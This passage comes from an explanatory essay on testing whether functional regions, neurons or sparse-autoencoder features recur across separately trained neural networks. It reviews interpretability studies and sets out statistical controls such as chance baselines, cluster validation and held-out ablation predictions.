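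In GPT-2, tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.67 times as much as tasks in different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.57. This is good evidence that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on the model being able to reason. By Han and colleagues' own standardised measure, GPT-2's effect was about half as large as the weakest effect among the six large models (0.37 against 0.68), although they describe it as an order of magnitude weaker than in any of them.

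The study does not report a tau between GPT-2 and the large models, though one would be useful. If it were 0.5, for example, much of the agreement among the large models could come from the prompts.

The six models also differ in size, architecture and training data, rather than being reruns of one recipe. A pattern that recurs despite those differences would probably recur with a new random seed, but the models are not fully independent, because two are from Mistral and two are from Qwen. Without reruns, we also can't tell how much of the disagreement between models is due to the recipe. If two runs of one recipe also had a tau of about 0.70, chance differences between runs could account for all of it, whereas if reruns had a tau of 0.95, most of it would come from differences in design and data.

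### Parcels of features

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for regions without choosing a task for each one in advance. They also used features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

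h ≈ b + Σ a_f d_f, summed over the features f.

Here h is the list of the layer's activations, b is a constant, d_f is the direction of feature f, and a_f is how active the feature is. For any input, nearly all the a_f are zero. In Gemma2-2B, the dictionary has 16,384 features for each layer.

Sun and colleagues recorded the features of three models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B, on a large collection of test questions. They discarded features that were rarely active or responded to nearly everything, then clustered the rest by their responses, with a small penalty for grouping features from distant layers. They call each cluster a parcel, after the parcels in brain maps.

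They chose 270 parcels for Gemma2-2B by scoring every multiple of ten from 10 to 300. The gap statistic made up 40% of the score. It compares the tightness of the clusters with that of clusters in structureless data, a kind of comparison the robot study lacked. The other 60% came from a language model, which rated how well a short description fitted each parcel and checked whether any two descriptions were redundant.

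The number 270 therefore depends partly on what a language model can easily describe. It is also close to the top of the range, so a wider search might have produced a higher number. Sun and colleagues rescaled each part of the score to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates, which can give small differences a lot of weight. If redundancy varied only between 10% and 12%, it would count as much as if it varied between 10% and 90%. The researchers say they used the ratings only to choose a level of detail, not to validate the parcels.

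### Matching parcels by their descriptions

Sun and colleagues matched parcels across models by their descriptions. For each parcel in one model, they found the five parcels in another model with the most similar descriptions, then used a language model to judge how similar their functions were. They then tested whether one parcel's activity predicted its partner's activity on new sentences. The predictions were substantially better for matched parcels than for random pairs.

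This is evidence of recurrence, because the descriptions could have matched without the activity matching. But random parcels are an easy baseline, because a parcel for computer code in one model will correlate better with any parcel for programming in another than with a random parcel about, say, emotions. A harder test would compare each partner with the other candidates from the same list of five.

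Sun and colleagues also report that matched parcels were more likely than random pairs to have the same or partly similar functions. This adds little, because the researchers had matched the parcels by how similar their functions were.

The correlations also don't show that matched parcels affect the output in the same way. Sun and colleagues found that strengthening a parcel moved a model's answers towards the parcel's description, but they ran that experiment only on Gemma2-2B. Running it on the matched parcels of all three models would show whether their effects recur too.

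### Retraining the autoencoder

Using features adds another source of variation, because the autoencoder also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. TopK autoencoders, a newer design, depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders.

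The language model did not change in this experiment. So when features differ between two separately trained models, some of the difference may come from the autoencoders. To find out how much, one could retrain the autoencoder on a single model and use the resulting mismatch as a baseline.

The disagreement may be less serious than the 30% figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of how a text is written.

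Even when individual features are unstable, the subspace they span can recur. Suppose that one autoencoder has features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any feature in the other, so none would match at a threshold of 0.8. Yet both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of agreement in a synthetic model whose true features they knew, and they argue that it also explains the unstable features of real models.

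Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a possible reason why common features are more stable. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a larger autoencoder recovers more of the true features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger size tested, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Peng and colleagues did not vary the seed, but their theory fits the finding that unstable features tend to be rare.

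This is mildly good news for NeuroCogMap, because Sun and colleagues discarded features active in fewer than 3% of samples for the Gemma models and 1% for Llama, which probably removed many of the unstable ones. A parcel could also recur even if its individual features changed, just as a region can recur without matching neurons. But the researchers tested the map's stability by changing the clustering settings, not by retraining the autoencoders.

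### Reruns of one recipe

None of the three large studies of language models compares networks that differ only in the random seed. Small networks take much less compute to retrain, and some develop groups of neurons for particular tasks. Han and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues, *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, in which simple recurrent networks trained on several tasks developed sets of neurons that were each engaged in only one task.

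This sort of specialisation suits the top-down method because the tasks can serve as the test. An experimenter could find the neurons engaged in each task in every run, then compare which tasks share neurons in each run, as Han and colleagues did with their six models.

Whether a network has sets of neurons with distinct functions may depend on its training recipe, including its activation function. In Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, sets of neurons could separate two tasks when the activation function was softplus, but not when it was tanh. If a test that selects neurons found no recurring regions in tanh networks, the same functions might still recur as mixtures of neurons.

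## How should one test that a region recurs across training runs?

To test whether a region recurs, a researcher needs several networks trained the same way, a rule for finding the region in each one, and an estimate of how similar the networks would look by chance. The steps below would suit a network like the robot controller if it were trained in simulation, where dozens of runs are feasible.

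### Decide what should recur

Two runs can be alike in at least three ways. They may have similar populations of neurons, with about the same mixture of strong and weak effects. They may have matching neurons, so that most neurons in one run have a counterpart in the other. Or they may have matching regions, meaning the same rule picks out a set of neurons in each run, and removing these sets has the same effect in both, while removing random sets doesn't.

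Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish another. For example, two layers whose neurons each push left or right at random have similar populations but no regions. The steering network with one left-turn neuron and the steering network with four share a region but have no matching neurons.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components of two models may match: they may do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same point in training, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. He tested depth and timing on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia language models. In every model the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their depth varied more. In the smallest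 model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

The strength of this attention over the course of training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model. The shared timing is better evidence, because the correlation was 0.95 even between models of different sizes, and any two curves that start low and rise will correlate. Trott did not ablate the heads, so they may still differ in how they affect the model's predictions.

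### Change only the seed

Lillian and colleagues trained each controller on a different wire. If their regions had failed to match, nobody could have told whether the seed or the wire was responsible. It is better to show that regions recur across seeds on one wire before varying the wire.

Changing only the random seed can move a function to another layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined reruns of Pythia-14M that were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The ability to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words developed in much the same way across runs, but the layer containing the most important attention heads varied. An experimenter who searched only one layer would have concluded that the function was missing from some runs.

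The result also applies only to the training recipe that produced the runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 types of small language model, with 50 runs for most types and five for the largest. In the deeper models, attention heads matched much better between runs when the training algorithm shrank the weights slightly at every step, separately from its other updates (decoupled weight decay). The models predicted text about as well with or without this change. A region could therefore recur under one recipe but not under another that works about as well.

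### Form groups on one half of the inputs

A researcher who picks neurons for their response to some images should measure those neurons' effects on other images. Suppose 200 neurons have nothing to do with left turns, so their scores on a left-turn test differ only by noise. The top 20 will still average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the images used to pick them. On new images, their expected advantage is zero.

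Both halves need the same mixture of images. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that differently worded versions of one task activate distinct circuits (a circuit is a part of the network that supposedly carries out a task). If one half contained all the images of sharp turns, a difference between the halves could be mistaken for instability.

The grouping may also depend on which inputs the researcher used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) resampled the inputs for several tasks and found that the circuits changed, especially in larger models. *Demystifying Variance* finds that a modified method, CEAP, gives more consistent circuits across four separate sets of 1,000 examples, without making them less faithful to the model.

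One can check the grouping method within each run by dividing the grouping images into two sets, forming groups from each set, and measuring how well the two groupings agree. If two groupings of the same network share only 60% of their neurons, a 60% overlap between matched neurons in different runs may be the most the method can achieve.

### Ablate in two ways

The experimenter then removes each group in two ways, once by replacing its neurons' activations with zeros and once by replacing them with their averages, and records the effect profile of each removal on the second half of the images. *Causal Abstraction* lists random noise as another common replacement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) counts the type of ablation as one of eight choices that together determine which circuit a researcher finds.

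If groups match only under zero ablation, the match may come from constant offsets. If they match only under mean ablation, the networks may respond to the images in the same way but have different offsets. A claim about what a region does on left turns should be based on the part of the effect that changes with the image.

### How good is the best match by chance?

Suppose the experimenter takes a group from one run and searches ten groups in another run for the one with the most similar effect profile. The search will return the best of the ten even if the two runs have nothing in common. The figures in this calculation come from elementary geometry rather than from a study.

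Cosine similarity compares the directions of two profiles. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For random directions in d independent dimensions, it averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.144 for d = 48. The highest of ten such values lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above 0, so the best match among ten random profiles has an expected similarity of 1.54 × 0.144 ≈ 0.22.

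In two dimensions, the angle between two random directions is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 180°. The smallest of ten such angles averages 180°/11, or about 16°, and the cosine of 16° is 0.96.

| Candidates searched | Expected best similarity, 48 dimensions | Average angle to the nearest, 2 dimensions | Cosine of that angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 16° | 0.96 |
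| 200 | 0.39 | 0.9° | 0.9999 |

The robot study's profiles may have varied in little more than two dimensions. In that case, the nearest of ten random profiles would have a similarity above 0.9 to a given profile about 79% of the time. A group would have such a match in all four other runs 39% of the time. So about four of a run's ten groups would seem to recur in every run even if the networks had no regions.

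To correct for this, the experimenter shuffles the neurons of each run into random groups of the same sizes, measures their profiles, searches for the best matches exactly as before, and repeats this many times. A real region should match better than the best matches among these random groups. Comparing the matched groups with randomly paired groups would not be enough, because random pairs skip the matching step and have an expected similarity of 0.

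A single set of random groups may not be representative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) checked its own random control by drawing eight more sets of attention heads, with the same number from each layer as the original. In OLMo 1B the results stayed within about one percentage point, but in Pythia 1B they depended heavily on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

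### Best matches in published studies

Bali and colleagues score each attention head by its best match in the same layer of another run. They compare attention patterns, which record how a head divides its attention among the tokens of a prompt. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. They conclude that heads in the middle layers are the least stable.

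The 0.70 is hard to judge without knowing what unrelated heads would score. Attention is never negative, and all heads agree on the first token, which can attend only to itself. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and the second attends entirely to the first in one head and entirely to itself in another. These heads do opposite things, but their patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With n tokens, two heads that each attend to one token at a time and agree only on the first have a similarity of 1/n. This falls from 0.2 at five tokens to 0.02 at 50, so it may contribute to the sharp drop in stability that Bali and colleagues found with longer prompts.

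They also found that heads in the same layer resemble each other more in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Even the wrong head would then match fairly well in the early and late layers, so the dip in the middle could partly reflect a lower chance level. When they searched all layers for each head's match instead of just one layer, the scores rose slightly, which they attribute simply to the larger number of candidates.

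Subtracting a chance level can distort comparisons between models of different sizes if that level depends on size. Suppose a neuron's best match is 0.80 in both a small and a large model, but the best random mixture is 0.28 in the small model and 0.32 in the large one. After subtraction, the neuron scores 0.52 in the small model and 0.48 in the large one, so it counts as universal only in the small model under Gurnee and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this could explain why GPT2-medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT2-small, and suggests using a baseline that stays fixed across sizes.

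Chance matches matter much less when profiles vary in many dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2's activations with different seeds, and counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a layer of 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2 small's, the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

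In an appendix, Peng and colleagues report how often features learned under one seed had a match under another. The share was 91.8% for autoencoders with 512 features, 87.0% for those with 4,096, and 54.5% for those with 32,768. Matches should be easier to find among more candidates, so chance matching doesn't explain the decline.

Agreement between seeds isn't sufficient evidence that a method has found real parts of a network. A rule that always returned neurons 1 to 20 would agree perfectly across seeds. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares ways of decomposing a network by their average best match between seeds, but adds that faithfulness to the network's mechanism is probably more important.

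### Choose the number of clusters against data that have none

A researcher testing one region can skip this step. Anyone who claims that groups come in six types has to show that the profiles form six clusters, and the silhouette score alone was not enough to show this for the robot.

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic, which Sun and colleagues used in choosing their 270 parcels. Let Wₖ be the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centres when there are k clusters. The statistic is

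Gap(k) = average of log Wₖ over random data sets − log Wₖ for the real data.

For example, the points 0, 1, 9 and 10 have W₁ = 82 and W₂ = 1, so dividing them into two clusters reduces the spread by a factor of 82. Four evenly spaced points from 0 to 10 have W₁ = 55.6 and W₂ = 11.1, a reduction by a factor of five. Dividing any data reduces the spread, so the evidence for two clusters is that the reduction is much larger for the real points than for the evenly spaced ones.

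The random data must vary in as many dimensions as the real data. Random points with the same variances and correlations as the real profiles meet this requirement. Shuffling each of the 48 numbers separately among the profiles, a common method, may not. If each profile is really two numbers repeated 24 times, shuffling destroys the repetition and spreads the points across 48 dimensions. The real profiles would then look clustered by comparison even if they were spread evenly over a plane.

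Another approach is to check whether the same clusters appear in new data. *Clustering stability*, a review by von Luxburg (2010), explains that an algorithm given too many clusters tends to divide a real cluster in different places each time. But the results can also be stable with too few clusters, and stability scores get worse as the number of clusters rises, even in data that has none. The shape of the data can also produce stability. For example, k-means with two clusters will nearly always cut a long, evenly filled rectangle across the middle, even though it contains no real clusters.

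Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, turn stability into a prediction. Applied to training runs, their method works as follows.

1. Put half of the runs in a training set and half in a test set, keeping all profiles from one run together.
2. Cluster each set separately into k clusters.
3. Assign every test profile to the nearest cluster centre from the training set.
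4. For each test cluster, calculate the share of pairs that remain together under this assignment. The lowest share is the prediction strength.

If a test cluster has five profiles and the training centres put four of them in one cluster and the fifth in another, six of its ten pairs remain together, a share of 0.6. Tibshirani and Walther recommend the largest number of clusters, k, with a prediction strength above 0.8 or 0.9. They tried the method on gene data from 85 breast cancer patients, in which an earlier study had found at least four classes. Even the main division into two scored 0.59. The same calculation on random clouds of points would show how much of a high score comes from the shape of the data.

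### Count runs, not groups

Groups from one network all come from the same starting weights, so ten of them are not ten independent tests of whether training produces a region. If measurements on groups from the same run have a correlation of 0.3, the average over 50 groups, ten from each of five runs, is only as precise as the average of 50/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 14, independent measurements. With a correlation of 1, it is only as precise as the average of five independent measurements.

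Pairs of runs aren't independent either, because different pairs can share a run. Nandan and colleagues compared one reference model with four others, so an unusual reference model would affect all four comparisons. Five runs form ten pairs, but the sample size is still five.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released a set of retrained copies of the language model BERT, accounts for this with a method called the Multi-Bootstrap, which treats both the training seeds and the test examples as random samples. For the robot, a researcher would draw runs and images with replacement, recalculate the average match, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the averages then reflects the uncertainty from both the runs and the images, and adding images reduces only the uncertainty from the images.

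A few runs can rule out chance but can't show how often a region recurs. A region that recurs in only 55% of runs would still appear in all of five runs about 5% of the time, so finding a region in five out of five runs only rules out recurrence rates below 55% at the 5% level. Finding it in twenty out of twenty would rule out rates below 86%.

### Predict the effect in a new run

The decisive test uses runs that played no part in developing the method. In these runs, the experimenter identifies the region without ablating anything and predicts what removing it will do.

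1. In the first set of runs, find a rule that picks out the region from activations alone, such as the 20 neurons with the largest difference in average activation between left and right turns.
2. Ablate the region in those runs and average its effect profiles. This average is the prediction.
3. Write down the rule, the prediction and the standard for success.
4. Apply the rule to a new run.
5. Ablate the neurons it picks, and compare the result with the prediction on images not used in step 4.
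6. Do the same for random groups of equal size from the same layer, and for groups of neurons that are equally active.

The experimenter should use a rule to choose the group before measuring the effect of ablating it, because a search for a group with the predicted effect would find something close to it by chance. The rule also can't use outgoing weights in the last layer. With a linear readout, those weights directly determine how each neuron affects the output, so the rule would select for the effect that the ablation is meant to test. Gradient-based scores have the same problem.

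The closest published test is probably *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026). It removes a feature found by one autoencoder, removes its match from an autoencoder trained with another seed, and compares the changes in the output of an image encoder. Only the autoencoders differ, since both describe the same network. Its error measure would also suit retrained networks. If p is the predicted change for an image and m the measured one, the error is

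E = Σ(m − p)² / Σp², summed over the images.

Here are four possible results for a region that should reduce left steering by 3 units on left turns and do nothing on right turns.

| Result in the new run | Left turn 1 | Left turn 2 | Right turn 1 | Right turn 2 | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | −3.2 | −2.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Half the effect | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Same shift for every image | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
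| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A run could count as a success if the region's error is lower than that of every one of 19 random groups. By chance, a single run would succeed about once in 20 tries, and at least three of five runs would succeed in only about one in 900 experiments.

Before using up any new runs, the experimenter should try the procedure on a copy of an old network with its neurons shuffled. The procedure should find exactly the same neurons under their new numbers and give the same E as for the original. Untrained networks should fail the test.

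### What would each result mean?

Success in nearly all new runs would show that the recipe reliably produces neurons with this response and this effect. It would justify calling these neurons a "region" if they also beat the equally active groups. It would not show that individual neurons match across runs, or that the rule finds every neuron involved.

The test can partly succeed in several ways. If the effect has the right pattern but half the predicted size, the function may be spread over more neurons in the new run than the rule selects. The experimenter can test this by enlarging the region in steps fixed in advance. *Carrying Feature Ablations* does something similar by replacing one feature with up to eight from the other autoencoder. If the effect appears in only some runs, training may have more than one solution, and the result to report is the share of runs that show the effect.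 If the region has a larger effect than random groups but not than equally active ones, the runs may share only a tendency for those neurons to be active.

A failure has at least three possible explanations. The rule may be unreliable, which the experimenter can check by applying it to new images in the original runs. Other neurons may take over when the region is off, and removing groups in pairs would help to reveal this. If neither explanation holds, the function may exist in the new run but in neurons that respond differently to the images. A search by ablation could find them, provided the experimenter runs the same search on random groups as a control.

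If that search finds nothing either, the claim that this recipe produces the region is probably wrong, but the runs might still share an algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group consistently learned the same type of algorithm, while the specific representations varied with the seed.
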